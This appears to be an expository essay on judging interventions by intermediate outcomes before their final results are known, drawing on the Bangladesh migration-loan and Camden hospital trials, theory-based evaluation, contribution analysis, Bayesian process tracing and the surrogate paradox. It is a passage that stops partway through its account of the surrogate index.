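# Intermediate causal steps as interim evidence that an intervention works

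## Judging an intervention before its outcome is known

An intervention is anything people do to bring about or prevent a result, such as a social programme, a drug, a change to a product or a safeguard on a machine. That result is its final outcome. People who run or pay for an intervention often have to decide whether to expand, alter or stop it before anyone can observe the final outcome. A common response is to write down the steps by which the intervention should work and check whether the early ones have happened. Findings about those early steps are interim evidence when they inform a decision that cannot wait, and how much to rely on them depends on the decision.

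The most obvious reason a final outcome is missing is that it comes late. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, the evaluation scholar Carol Weiss warned that the effects of American initiatives to lift whole neighbourhoods out of poverty would appear only after a time lag of unknown length. Even the right outcome can mislead when it is measured early. Policy circles hailed a welfare-to-work programme in San Diego as a great success when, after two years, about 6 percent more of its participants than of a control group had jobs, but a follow-up at five years found that some of the difference had faded.

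Other outcomes are rare. Suppose a plant has a certain kind of explosion once every twenty years on average, and the operator fits a new safety valve. Even if the valve is useless, there is about a 95% chance of no explosion in the next year, so a year without one is almost no evidence that the valve works. Waiting for the outcome can also cause harm. The most direct proof that a safeguard does not work is the accident it should have prevented, and patients with a fast-moving fatal disease will die during a long trial of a promising drug.

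### The causal chain and the counterfactual

No Lean Season, a lending programme in northern Bangladesh, is a convenient example. *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023) reports that wages there are low and food is expensive in the weeks before the main harvest, and that more than half of landless rural households cut back on meals. Many families send someone, almost always a man, to work in another part of the country, but others cannot afford the bus fare. The programme offered poor households an interest-free loan of 1,000 taka (about 12 dollars), enough for the fare and a few nights' lodging.

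The loan is meant to help through a series of steps. A family hears of the loan and takes it, one member travels, the traveller finds work, the earnings come home, and the family eats better. This sequence is the causal chain, and each claim that one step causes the next is a link. Food consumption is the final outcome, and the measurable steps before it, such as migration, are intermediate outcomes. These terms vary between fields. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Theory-Based Approaches to Evaluation*, a guide for Canadian federal evaluators, puts "ultimate outcomes" at the end of the chain and divides the middle into immediate and intermediate outcomes. It calls the chain and its assumptions together a "theory of change", where assumptions are the events or conditions each link needs to work. One assumption behind the loans is that the cities and distant farms will still have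 jobs when many more men arrive at once.

The effect of an intervention is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can directly observe what would have happened, which is called the counterfactual, so evaluators look for a group of people who did not receive the intervention but resemble those who did. The most reliable way to get such a group is to choose at random who receives the intervention.

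A trial in Camden, New Jersey, shows how misleading a before-and-after comparison can be without a control group. The Camden Coalition, a local health organisation, sent nurses, social workers and community health workers to visit patients who kept returning to hospital, arrange their appointments and help them apply for benefits. Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, randomly assigned 800 such patients to either this programme or usual care. Programme patients' probability of a hospital admission was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before, but admissions in the control group fell similarly. Within 180 days of discharge, 62.3% of programme patients had returned to hospital, compared with 61.7% of the control group.

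The reason is regression to the mean. The programme enrolled people when their hospital use was exceptionally high, and such use tends to fall afterwards with or without help. The before-and-after figure also depended on the choice of baseline. When Finkelstein and colleagues used the period from 12 to 18 months before enrolment, the same patients showed a 29-point rise in the probability of admission.

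### A step that occurred and a step that the intervention caused

Whether a step would have happened without the intervention is a question that applies to every step in the chain, but it is easy to forget for the intermediate ones. *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* distinguishes between establishing that an initial event took place, that a later outcome occurred, and that the event caused the outcome. A progress report can establish the first two without establishing the third.

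The lender's records in Bangladesh would have given a misleading picture of whether its migration loans were working. In two pilots, in 2008 and 2014, offering loans to a small share of a village's eligible households raised the proportion who sent a migrant by 22 to 25 percentage points, from a base of about 35%. The programme then grew to cover more than 140,000 eligible households a year. In 2018, about 41% of eligible households took a loan and sent a migrant, the same share as in 2008. But when Mitchell and colleagues compared villages randomly chosen to receive the offer with villages that were not, they found that it had raised migration by only 12 points in the original pilot districts, and not at all in the new ones. For 2017, the estimate in the pilot districts was 4 points, which they could not distinguish from zero, even though over 90% of borrowers migrated that year, compared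 with just under two thirds in the 2008 pilot.

The records looked good and many people migrated, but the randomised comparison showed that the loans caused little of the migration. Mitchell and colleagues' favoured explanation is that the loan officers' employer judged them by the number of loans they made. A family that already plans to send someone away is a safe customer, but the loan does not change what the family does. A family that would travel only with a loan is harder to recognise, and an officer who pursues it may waste effort on people who will never go. Survey answers fit this explanation. Only just over half of the households due to receive an offer in 2018 remembered one, and those who did tended to have the characteristics that predict migration without a loan. This evidence is indirect, since nobody recorded how the officers spent their time, but the gap between the records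 and the randomised comparison exists whether or not the explanation is right.

### Three uses, in rising order of strength

The least ambitious use of an intermediate finding is to discover early that a step in the causal chain has failed. Weiss's later note for the Harvard Family Research Project gives the example of organisers who call meetings so that residents of a poor neighbourhood will press for better schools, but the residents do not come. Evaluators can report this at once, without spending years collecting data on the schools.

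More was at stake with No Lean Season, a programme that offered loans for seasonal migration. In *No Lean Season 2017 summary of results*, Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues (2018) found that households in villages with loan offers were about one percentage point more likely to migrate than households in control villages, with a standard error of 3.6 points. This is compatible with no effect and very far from the pilot results. Calorie intake, food spending and income showed no detectable change either. According to *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program*, Evidence Action, the non-profit behind the programme, responded by pausing fundraising for the loans, adjusting the design and starting a second large trial. It closed the programme in 2019, before that trial had finished, partly because of the 2017 results and partly because it had broken with its local partner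 over bribery allegations, which an outside investigation could not corroborate.

A more demanding use is to support a provisional decision. The decision-maker treats success in the early steps as a reason to continue while the remaining evidence comes in, for example by funding another year or allowing a new system into limited service. An interim safety case supports this kind of decision by giving a structured argument that a system is safe enough for some restricted use, although part of the evidence is still outstanding. The decision relies on the later steps also succeeding. How bad it is if they fail depends on how easily the decision can be reversed, so the terms for withdrawal deserve as much attention as the evidence for going ahead.

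The strongest use of an intermediate outcome is as a replacement for the final one, called a surrogate. Weiss illustrates this with programmes that help people to stop smoking. Evaluators count how many participants quit but do not follow them for decades to see who falls ill, because earlier research has already shown that quitting reduces disease and death. The substitution is reasonable because the benefit comes from not smoking, and it should be about the same whether a person quit because of a support group or a leaflet. Evaluators still need a comparison group to measure a programme's effect on quitting, since some smokers quit without help.

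Weiss allows the same for any indicator of progress that is firmly enough connected to the long-range outcome. This standard is hard to meet. She judged that some of the assumptions she identified behind the neighbourhood initiatives had good support and that others conflicted with earlier research, but she found the evidence for most of them inconclusive.

### Why a broken step is more informative than a confirmed one

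Finding a break in the causal chain requires much less background knowledge than the other two uses. In a simple chain, where each step works only through the one before it, the final effect is roughly the product of the effects at each link. If any link has zero effect, the product is zero, whatever the others are. But when the first link's effect is comfortably above zero, the final effect could still be anything, including zero, until someone measures the remaining links.

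If an expected step is not observed, a person who concludes that the chain has failed must assume that the step was necessary, that the measurement would have detected it, and that enough time had passed for it to appear. These assumptions concern only the step itself, but they can fail. Weiss notes, for example, that statistics for a whole neighbourhood may hardly move when a programme helps only a small fraction of the residents. A person who concludes from a confirmed step that the final outcome will follow must also make assumptions about every later link, and assume that the intervention does no separate harm by another path.

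People offered two explanations for the Camden trial's disappointing result. Better coordination of care might not keep such patients out of hospital, or the Coalition might have failed to deliver it. To find out, Finkelstein, Cantor and colleagues linked 561 of the 800 participants to their records in Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes (*The Camden Coalition Care Management Program Improved Intermediate Care Coordination*, 2024). Within 14 days of leaving hospital, 42% of the programme group had seen a doctor or other provider at an office, compared with 27% of the control group. Because the trial assigned participants to groups at random, this difference shows that the programme improved this intermediate step. Yet readmissions had not detectably fallen. Finkelstein and colleagues read this as a sign that coordination alone is not enough for patients with such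 complicated lives.

That reading seems right, but a modest benefit from the visits remains possible. If early visits were the only route to a benefit, then 15 extra patients in 100 with an early visit could mean at most 15 fewer in 100 back in hospital, and the original trial could rule out only a fall of more than about 6. More than half of the programme's patients also still went without a visit in the first fortnight. Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), a team that includes Camden Coalition staff, reported in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* that greater participation went with lower readmission rates at 30 and 90 days. This association comes from a secondary analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, but it leaves open whether better delivery would have helped.

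Finding a broken step does not explain why it broke. For the 2017 result in Bangladesh, Bryan and colleagues considered wider eligibility, misdirected effort by the loan officers, poor enforcement of the condition that borrowers travel, severe flooding that delayed the work, and the possibility that the loans do little at that scale. They called the evidence for all of these weak. The trial refuted only the claim that this chain had worked in that place and year. When Evidence Action closed the programme, it said it was not concluding that migration subsidies do not work.

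The rule has an exception for interventions that work by several routes. Weiss gives the example of a counselling programme for young people. The counsellor may help a young woman to understand her situation, serve as a role model, pass on practical information about jobs, or refer her to somebody more useful. If she learned nothing about jobs, that route has failed, but the other three remain. Weiss advises following several routes at once and abandoning one only when its effects have petered out.

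Even the migration loans could have helped without causing any extra migration, because a family that was going to send someone anyway might still gain from borrowing without interest. The loans' failure to increase migration could not rule this out. Mitchell and colleagues had to check it separately by comparing earnings, consumption and financial status between villages with and without the offer. The differences were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

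## Theory-based evaluation: following one programme step by step

In theory-based evaluation, evaluators write down every causal step they can identify between a programme and its final outcome, collect data on each, and look for the point at which the sequence stops. Carol Weiss recommended this method in a 1972 textbook and set out the full case for it in a 1995 paper on neighbourhood initiatives. She explained it there with a simpler programme, which trains disadvantaged young people so that they find and keep jobs.

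### A job-training programme in fifteen steps

The programme teaches a trade and work habits such as arriving on time and getting along with a supervisor. Its sponsors believe that these young people are out of work mainly because they lack such skills and habits. The main cause could instead be a local shortage of entry-level jobs, a lack of transport or child care, or better pay from illegal work. If so, even perfectly delivered training could change little.

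Weiss breaks the sponsors' theory into fifteen assumptions. The programme offers training for attractive occupations in places that young people can reach. They hear about it, sign up and attend regularly, with a stipend or child care if they need it. The trainers turn up regularly, teach well and give supportive advice. The young people learn the lessons and adopt the values. They then look for work, and the area has jobs with adequate pay. Employers hire them, they perform well, their employers support them, and they stay on as regular workers with good earnings.

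An evaluator can check the first nine of these steps while the course is running. The other six concern what happens afterwards, although an evaluator can find out before the course starts whether the area has jobs. Steps fail in both groups. Some trainees drop out or are taught badly, while others learn skills that do not match the local job market, or find jobs and soon leave them. Weiss thought this explained why even the best such programmes raised employment by only 5 to 10 percent.

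She had four reasons for tracking the steps. Money for evaluation is scarce, and writing out the chain of steps helps evaluators spend it on the assumptions still in doubt. When several evaluations test the same assumption, their results can be combined into general knowledge. Staff who have to state their theory may discover that they are working against each other, as when a preschool teacher believes in unconditional affection but the supervisor wants children to earn approval by learning their numbers. Finally, voters and politicians use causal stories to think about poverty, so evidence about those stories may influence them more than test scores do.

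Weiss also thought that tracking the steps made it more plausible that the programme, rather than some outside event, had produced the results. In 1995 she added that it was too early for grand promises, because evaluators had completed only a few large studies of this kind. She was bolder in her later note for the Harvard Family Research Project. She wrote that when random assignment is impossible, evaluators may be able to show that a programme moved through its expected steps and that participants responded as expected at each one, and can then claim "a reasonable approximation of causal explanation".

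Weiss's claim is too generous if it requires only that the steps occurred. The migration loans in Bangladesh went through the expected steps but caused little of the migration. The claim is safer when the evaluator can also show that each step would not have happened anyway. Even then, an interim evaluation can support it only for the steps that have had time to occur.

### Four difficulties that Weiss conceded

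Weiss expected problems with theorising, measurement, testing and interpretation. Many practitioners work by intuition and dislike analysing their practice. When they do, colleagues may find they hold different theories, and agreeing on one can be painful. A published theory also gives critics something to attack, so experienced community leaders may prefer to keep theirs vague.

Some steps are hard to measure. In some of the neighbourhood initiatives, for example, one step is for welfare staff to begin acting as advocates for their clients instead of enforcing agency rules. Finding out whether this has happened is much harder than counting how many trainees attended.

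Testing is difficult because people often state their theories too loosely for any finding to count against them. Weiss recommends writing down what a theory does not assume as well as what it does. In her later work, she called many of the theories themselves "elementary, simplistic, partial, or even outright wrong" (quoted in the online essay *Carol Weiss and Program Theory*).

Even when every test succeeds, the results are hard to interpret. An unmeasured feature of one town may have helped the programme, in which case another town that copies the programme without that feature will not get the same result.

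Some of these worries proved justified in early practice. Birckmayer and Weiss (2000), in *Theory based evaluation in practice*, examined six published evaluations and found that the evaluators did not always explain how their data related to the programme's theory. The benefits they found were mostly practical. In at least one case the method revealed components that the programme did not need, and in at least one it showed how hard it is to expand a successful pilot.

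### Contribution analysis and its four conditions

John Mayne, who had worked for Canada's auditor general, turned the general idea into a procedure called contribution analysis. In ILAC's *Contribution Analysis*, a four-page brief from 2008 for people who manage agricultural research, he divides it into six steps:

1. State the causal question, and decide how much confidence the decision requires.
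2. Draw up the theory of change, including the risks to each link.
3. Gather the evidence that already exists.
4. Assemble a "contribution story", the argument that the programme helped to bring about the result, and look for its weak points.
5. Collect new evidence on those weak points.
6. Revise the story, and return to the fourth step if it is still weak.

Mayne infers that a programme contributed to a result when four conditions hold. The theory of change is plausible, and at least some of the key people agree on it. Staff carried out the planned activities. The expected results occurred along the chain. The evaluator has examined other influences and has either shown that they mattered little or acknowledged how much they contributed.

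Evaluators normally use this procedure to explain a result they have already observed. Before the final outcome is known, they can meet only some of the procedure's conditions. They can judge plausibility before the programme opens and confirm the activities as they happen, but they can verify the chain only as far as the latest step that has had time to occur. Other influences are the hardest to account for. Evaluators can rule out rival explanations for the steps so far and list the forces that may later act on the final outcome, but they cannot yet tell how strong those forces will be.

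The conditions that evaluators can meet early therefore concern the part of the chain where the programme has most control. Mayne distinguishes results that a programme controls, such as the number of workshops it holds, from results it influences through direct contact with people, such as what participants do next. The programme usually has only indirect influence on final outcomes, which many other factors also affect. He notes that the theory of change is usually much less developed for this part of the chain.

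Mayne does allow evaluators to stop early in some cases. If a vaccination programme has delivered its vaccinations, they can rely on evidence from earlier programmes to assume that immunity followed, much as Weiss was willing to count people who had quit smoking. If a programme tries to persuade a research organisation to work more collaboratively, the evaluator must also show that the organisation changed its behaviour and that the programme contributed to the change. The evaluator doesn't need to prove the later benefits again if earlier research has established them. For anything less well understood, Mayne wants evaluators to measure at least some of the later outcomes too.

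The label "contribution analysis" is only a rough guide to a report's quality. In *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis*, Nielsen and Lemire (2026) reviewed 53 publications on the method, concluded that it still needs quality standards, and proposed a tentative set. They repeat another evaluator's suggestion that some studies use the name without following the method. They also quote two experienced practitioners who say the work is so demanding that they cannot promise a rigorous analysis of more than a few causal questions in one evaluation. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group found that its evaluators used the method too little or inconsistently, and helped produce new guidance.

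That guidance describes how evaluators revise the initial theory as evidence comes in, until it explains what happened. This makes sense when the aim is to explain the past, but it is risky in an interim evaluation. An evaluator who redraws the chain to fit the first year's events cannot then count those events as confirming it. In *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation*, the political scientist Andrew Bennett argues that investigators may develop a theory from a case and test it on the same case, provided they use different and independent evidence for the test. A doctor does the same when ordering a second test for a patient after reaching an unexpected diagnosis.

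### Using a detailed chain to predict success

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright and her collaborators want programme designers to do much of this work before the programme starts. In *Making predictions of programme success more reliable*, written for Britain's aid ministry, Cartwright, Charlton and colleagues (2020) complain that the ministry rarely, if ever, puts all the necessary information into its theories of change. They give the example of programmes that paid parents to take their children to clinics that did not exist. They recommend one general theory for all the places where a programme might run, and a more concrete version for each place. The general theory of a cash-transfer programme might require that recipients can collect the money cheaply. In North Macedonia, the programme met this requirement by issuing cheques that people could cash at banks and post offices, a method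 that might not work elsewhere.

*Does this policy work here?* (Cartwright, Munro and Kelters, 2025) traces such a chain for a tax on sugary drinks in Barbados, drawing on research by Miriam Alvarado. The government introduces the tax and revenue officers collect it. Manufacturers then raise their prices, retailers raise theirs, and consumers buy fewer sugary drinks. For each link, the investigator asks what else must be in place, what could weaken or stop the effect, and what would protect against that.

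The tax raised manufacturers' prices less than expected because manufacturers found cheaper ways to make the drinks. Cartwright and her co-authors doubt that anyone could have guarded against this. An official who looked only at tax receipts would have seen that the tax was collected successfully but missed the smaller rise in prices.

The last link could work in two ways. Shoppers may buy less because the drinks cost more, which requires them to notice the rise and mind it more than they enjoy the drink. The government had also presented the tax as a health measure, so the higher price may remind shoppers that the drinks are bad for them. This works only if they care about their health, connect the price with the tax and remember the warning. An evaluator who knows which of these is happening can check for the conditions it depends on before another country copies the tax.

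In the 2025 guide, Cartwright and colleagues list eight kinds of fact that bear on whether a link works:

- The cause occurred.
- The effect occurred.
- No other cause was enough to explain the effect.
- The effect had the right size and came at the right time.
- The supporting conditions were present.
- Nothing blocked or weakened the link, or something protected it.
- The process by which the cause should produce the effect took place.
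- The surrounding social, legal or physical system allowed that process.

Some of these facts are more useful for rejecting a link than for supporting it. The link has failed if the cause or the effect is absent, but the presence of both is only fairly weak support. The support becomes strong only when the evaluator can also show, for example, that all the supporting conditions were present and nothing interfered.

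Before a programme starts, nobody can observe the size or timing of its effects, so a prediction must rest mainly on supporting conditions, possible obstacles and the surrounding system. Halfway through, an evaluator can use all eight kinds of fact to assess the finished steps but must still predict the rest. A progress report should therefore separate findings about the finished steps from predictions about the rest, because readers can easily mistake strong evidence about the finished steps for evidence about the whole chain.

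### How far one finding should change a belief

Process tracing, a method for explaining a single case, helps evaluators judge how much weight to give a single finding. Bennett compares it to detective work. The investigator lists the possible explanations, works out what traces each would have left, and looks for those traces. In *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (2014), Befani and Mayne combined process tracing with Mayne's procedure and explained its logic using Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in light of evidence.

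Let L be the claim that a link works and E a piece of evidence. Then

P(L given E) = P(L) × P(E given L) ÷ [P(L) × P(E given L) + P(not L) × P(E given not L)]

P(L), called the prior, is the evaluator's belief, before seeing the evidence, that the link works. The other two quantities are the probability of the evidence if the link works and its probability if the link does not.

An evaluator might start with a belief of 0.5 that finishing the course makes people look for work, which is one link in Weiss's chain. A survey then shows that most graduates applied for a job within a month. The evaluator would expect this result with probability 0.9 if the course has that effect, and with probability 0.6 if it doesn't, because many graduates would have applied anyway. The new belief is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6, which is only a small increase, even though the finding looks good in a progress report.

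Now suppose the survey shows that most graduates applied for jobs in the trade they had learned. If few of them would have done so without the course, the probability of this result if the theory were false might be only 0.1. Belief in the theory then rises to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. The theory predicted the evidence in both cases, but belief rises more here because this evidence would have been more surprising if the theory were false.

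The table below applies the same formula to two more findings, again from a prior of 0.5. It also shows the result when the evaluator looks for the evidence and does not find it. The probabilities are invented.

| Evidence | Probability if the link works | Probability if it does not | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most graduates applied for some job | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
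| Most applied for jobs in the trade they learned | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Most trainees attended the course | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| Several graduates, unprompted, credited the course for their decision to apply | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.42 |

Process tracers call evidence like attendance a hoop test, because its absence rules a theory out but its presence adds little support. Unprompted credit is closer to a smoking gun, which strongly supports a theory if found but weakens it only modestly if absent. Befani and Mayne advise starting with hoop tests, because these eliminate explanations quickly. In their invented example, girls' school results improve after a course for teachers, and one rival explanation is that a local garment factory closed, leaving girls more time to study. If the factory is still open, the evaluator can drop that explanation.

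Several weak findings can together provide stronger evidence than any one of them. A finding with a probability of 0.9 if a link works and 0.6 if it doesn't multiplies the odds that the link works by 1.5. Five such findings would raise belief from 0.5 to about 0.88, but only if they are independent. Five reports that all rely on the same manager's word provide little more evidence than one, and a manager with a stake in the programme might have praised it whatever happened.

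The probability of seeing the evidence if the link does not work is usually the hardest number to estimate without a control group. It can also change once people know what the evaluator will count. Bennett thinks evaluators benefit from being able to choose their indicators before a programme begins, but he warns that managers may then "game" them. The loan counts in Bangladesh may have lost much of their value as evidence in a similar way. Bennett recommends indicators that staff can achieve only by running the programme as intended, although very detailed ones may stop staff from improving it.

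Few evaluators have good grounds for precise probabilities. Bennett suggests trying several priors to see whether the conclusion changes, and reserving the full calculation for a few decisive pieces of evidence. Cartwright and her co-authors prefer words such as "weak" and "strong" in most practical cases. The arithmetic can still show which judgement a conclusion depends on. But the resulting probability measures confidence that a link works at all, not the size of its effect. An evaluator could be almost certain that the course made some people look for work, even if they were too few to matter.

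### From single links to the whole chain

A programme can succeed by a given route only if every link on that route works. If the links are independent, the probability that they all work is the product of their separate probabilities. Five links at 0.9 each give about 0.59, so an evaluator who is confident about every link should think the whole chain only slightly more likely than not to work. If all fifteen of Weiss's assumptions had a probability of 0.9, the result would be about 0.21. Each would need a probability of about 0.993 for the whole chain to reach 0.9.

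Suppose instead that four links each have a probability of 0.9 and the last has a probability of 0.3, which gives about 0.20 for the chain. After a year of the programme, the evaluator has confirmed the first four links so thoroughly that each rises to 1, and the chain rises to 0.3. Only evidence about the last link can raise it further, and an interim evaluation usually has to get that evidence from elsewhere.

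Real links are rarely independent. A capable manager may improve recruitment, teaching and contacts with employers at once, so the links tend to succeed or fail together. If each of five links has a probability of 0.9, the probability for the whole chain is between 0.5 and 0.9, depending on how the links are related. The upper limit matches a rule from Cartwright and her co-authors that a theory of change is no stronger than its weakest link. That rule is optimistic as an estimate, because a chain of many fairly strong links can be much weaker than any one of them. The calculation also covers only one route.

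### Can step-by-step evidence replace an experiment?

The methodologist Thomas Cook accepts theory-based evaluation as a help in planning programmes and as an addition to experiments, but in *The false choice between theory‐based evaluation and experimentation* (2000) he rejects it as an alternative to them. This position is reasonable, because a theory-based evaluation can replace an experiment only if the theory is precise enough to predict traces that nothing but the programme would leave, and the measurements are accurate enough to recognise them. A detective can sometimes identify a culprit without any comparison group, from traces that nobody else would have left. Job training seldom allows this, since people find work for many reasons and a trainee's new job looks like anyone else's.

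The Camden trial, which tested a programme for patients who kept returning to hospital, shows what can go wrong. If the Coalition had evaluated the programme without a control group, three of Mayne's four conditions would have looked secure, since the theory was plausible, staff did the planned work and admissions fell. The conclusion would then have depended on the fourth, and specifically on whether somebody thought of regression to the mean. Bennett's checklist of ten common rival explanations does not name it. The nearest entry is selection, which covers programmes that take the hardest cases first. The trial's control group protected against mistaking regression to the mean for an effect of the programme, whether or not anyone had thought of it.

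Evaluators who defend the method reply that an experiment is often unavailable. A programme may already be running before anyone asks for an evaluation, it may cover the whole population, or withholding it may be unethical. Befani and Mayne add that a comparison between groups shows that a cause had an effect, but not how. Cartwright and her co-authors point out that a policy may succeed in a trial and fail elsewhere. According to Nielsen and Lemire, Mayne accepted in his early papers that designs with a comparison group were better at establishing causes, but from about 2008 he grew sceptical of treating them as the standard. He came to believe that a programme in a complex setting works only as part of a package of causes, and that nobody can isolate its effect.

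The practical points are sound, but they do not answer Cook's objection, because the remaining evidence is no stronger when an experiment is impossible. Mayne's argument about packages of causes also goes too far. The programme in Camden worked alongside doctors, families and benefit offices, and random assignment still gave a clear estimate of what the programme added in that setting. His argument does show that the estimate may not hold where the other causes differ.

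For interim decisions, the choice between randomising a programme and following its steps is less stark, because evaluators can do both at once. Random assignment lets them see early on which intermediate steps the programme has caused, although late outcomes still take as long to appear. Tracking the steps also helps the experiment. In a randomised study of an American school reform that Cook helped to run, three of the ten control schools borrowed parts of the programme, though not its central ones. This made the two groups more alike, which nobody would have known without the yearly data from the schools.

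Some philosophers of science hold that establishing that one thing causes another normally requires both evidence that the two are correlated and evidence of a mechanism that could explain the correlation. This position, evidential pluralism, grew out of work on medicine that Federica Russo and Jon Williamson published in 2007. Both kinds of evidence are needed because a correlation may be due to a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the effect, and a mechanism may be too weak to matter or another mechanism may cancel it out. Either kind of evidence can come from experiments or from other research.

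Judged this way, Camden had good evidence for the first part of a mechanism but no correlation between being in the programme and staying out of hospital. A new programme that helps people to stop smoking has stronger support, because earlier research has found evidence of both a mechanism and a correlation for its last link. Most interim evaluations have evidence only for the early steps of a mechanism. An evidential pluralist would also want evidence that the intervention is correlated with the final outcome. Until that outcome appears, such evidence can come only from earlier studies of sufficiently similar interventions.

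## The conditions under which confirmed links predict the final outcome

Earlier studies can provide evidence about the part of a causal chain that evaluators cannot yet observe at the interim stage, but only if their findings carry over to the new intervention. Statisticians have worked out what this requires, mostly for chains with one intervention, one intermediate outcome and one final outcome. Even in a chain this short, the intervention can do harm when every link is real and positive.

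### Two links and a side path

Let T be the intervention (1 for people who receive it and 0 for people who do not), S the intermediate outcome and Y the final outcome, with higher values of S and Y being better. Let a be the effect of T on S, and b the effect on Y of raising S by one unit. T may also affect Y by a side path, a route that does not pass through S. Let c be the effect by that route. If these effects are the same for everyone and simply add up, then

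total effect of T on Y = ab + c

Suppose a job-search course raises the share of people with a job after three months by 30 percentage points (a = 0.3), and having a job at three months raises the chance of steady work five years later by 40 points (b = 0.4). The course also steers people away from vocational training, which lowers their chance of steady work by 15 points whether or not they found a job quickly (c = −0.15). The total effect is ab + c = 0.12 − 0.15 = −0.03, so the course would leave people slightly less likely to have steady work even if an evaluator had confirmed both links beyond doubt.

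The total turns negative when the side path does more harm than the chain does good, which here means any c below −0.12. When the effect on S is larger, it takes more harm elsewhere to make the total negative, but measuring S can't show how much harm there is. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) gives chemotherapy as an example. Doctors may use the growth of a cancer over six months as a surrogate for survival, but chemotherapy can also damage the heart, kidneys and nervous system. Side paths can also help, as when an interest-free loan benefits a family that would have sent a migrant anyway.

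### How a helpful chain can do harm without a side path

Even when an evaluator has ruled out every side path, multiplying a by b can give the wrong answer. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) reproduces an example that shows why. The statisticians Chen, Geng and Jia invented it with drugs against irregular heartbeats in mind. In the example, S and Y are each either good or bad, T affects Y only through S, and the population contains two groups that the evaluator cannot tell apart.

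| | Group A (30% of people) | Group B (70% of people) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of good S without T | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Chance of good S with T | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Chance of good Y if S is bad | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Chance of good Y if S is good | 0.98 | 0.99 |

T lowers the chance of good S by 0.19 in group A and raises it by 0.97 in group B. The average effect is 0.3 × (−0.19) + 0.7 × 0.97 = 0.622. Changing S from bad to good raises the chance of good Y by 0.98 in group A and 0.01 in group B, an average of 0.301. Multiplying the two averages gives a predicted increase of 0.187 in the chance of good Y from T.

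The true effect is the average of the effects within each group, weighted by group size. The effect is −0.19 × 0.98 = −0.186 in group A and 0.97 × 0.01 = 0.010 in group B, which gives a weighted average of −0.049. In a trial, T would raise the share of people with good S from 31% to 93% but lower the share with good Y from 97% to 93%.

T greatly improves S in the 70% of people for whom S hardly matters, and worsens it in the 30% for whom S matters enormously. The product of two averages is not the average of the products, so when effects differ between people the formula needs another term:

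total effect = ab + c + Cov(a, b)

Cov(a, b) is the covariance of the two effects across groups. It is positive if T improves S most in the people who benefit most from better S, and negative if T improves S most in those who benefit least. In the example it is −0.236, which outweighs the predicted gain of 0.187. If either effect is the same for everyone, the covariance is zero and multiplying the average effects gives the correct result.

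Chen, Geng and Jia called this kind of reversal the surrogate paradox: T improves S on average, and better S improves Y on average, yet T worsens Y on average. They chose extreme numbers to prove that a reversal is possible, so their example doesn't show how often one occurs. But the pattern behind it is easy to imagine. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) describes a streaming service whose product change gets loyal subscribers to watch much more and people close to cancelling to watch slightly less. Total viewing and cancellations both rise. The imaginary job-search course is another case of the paradox, caused by a side path.

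### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a test for surrogates. S passes if Y is independent of T given S. This means that once an evaluator knows a patient's S, learning which treatment the patient had should not improve the prediction of Y.

The example of Chen, Geng and Jia fails this test badly, even though T has no side path. Among people with bad S, 97% of the untreated have good Y, compared with 10% of the treated. Nearly all the untreated people with bad S belong to group B, who do well even when S is bad. Of the treated people with bad S, 90% belong to group A, whose outcome depends on S. Group membership confounds S and Y, so comparing people with the same S mixes the effect of group membership with the effect of T. Randomising T cannot prevent this, because nobody randomised S.

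If Prentice's criterion holds in a randomised trial, an evaluator can calculate the effect on Y from how T changes the distribution of S and the average Y at each value of S. The relationship between S and these averages is an association, which may differ from the causal effect b. In an example from Ma and colleagues, T raises S by 1 unit, each unit of S raises Y by 1, and T lowers Y by 2 through a side path, so the total effect is −1. A hidden factor raises S and lowers Y by exactly the amount needed for Prentice's criterion to hold. In the data, average Y is therefore 1 unit lower for each additional unit of S. An evaluator who uses this association correctly predicts −1, while one who has established only that both causal links are positive predicts a gain.

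This matters for theory-based evaluation, which usually aims to show that each step causes the next. Prentice's criterion supports predictions from the observed relation between S and Y, which may not be positive even if S has a positive effect on Y. The perfect cancellation in the example would be a coincidence in practice, but it shows that the criterion and the causal chain are separate pieces of evidence.

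A correct prediction of the average can also hide harm to individuals. In another of Ma and colleagues' examples, T makes nobody's S worse, better S makes nobody's Y worse, Prentice's criterion holds, and T raises the chance of good Y by 3 percentage points. Yet 23.5% of people have bad Y with T and would have had good Y without it. Ma and colleagues compare this with warfarin, which prevents strokes in certain heart patients but causes dangerous bleeding in some of them. This kind of harm cannot occur when S has only two values and T has no side path.

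### The surrogate index

Using several intermediate outcomes at once can make Prentice's criterion more believable. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines them into a single prediction of Y. The method needs two datasets. The new experiment records T and S but is too recent to record Y. An older dataset records S and Y but need not record who received T. Both also record X, people's characteristics before the intervention, such as age and past earnings.

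The surrogate index, written m(s, x), is the average Y in the older records among people with S = s and X = x. The evaluator calculates it for everyone in the new experiment. If the experiment assigned T at random, then

predicted effect on Y = average of m(S, X) with T − average of m(S, X) without T

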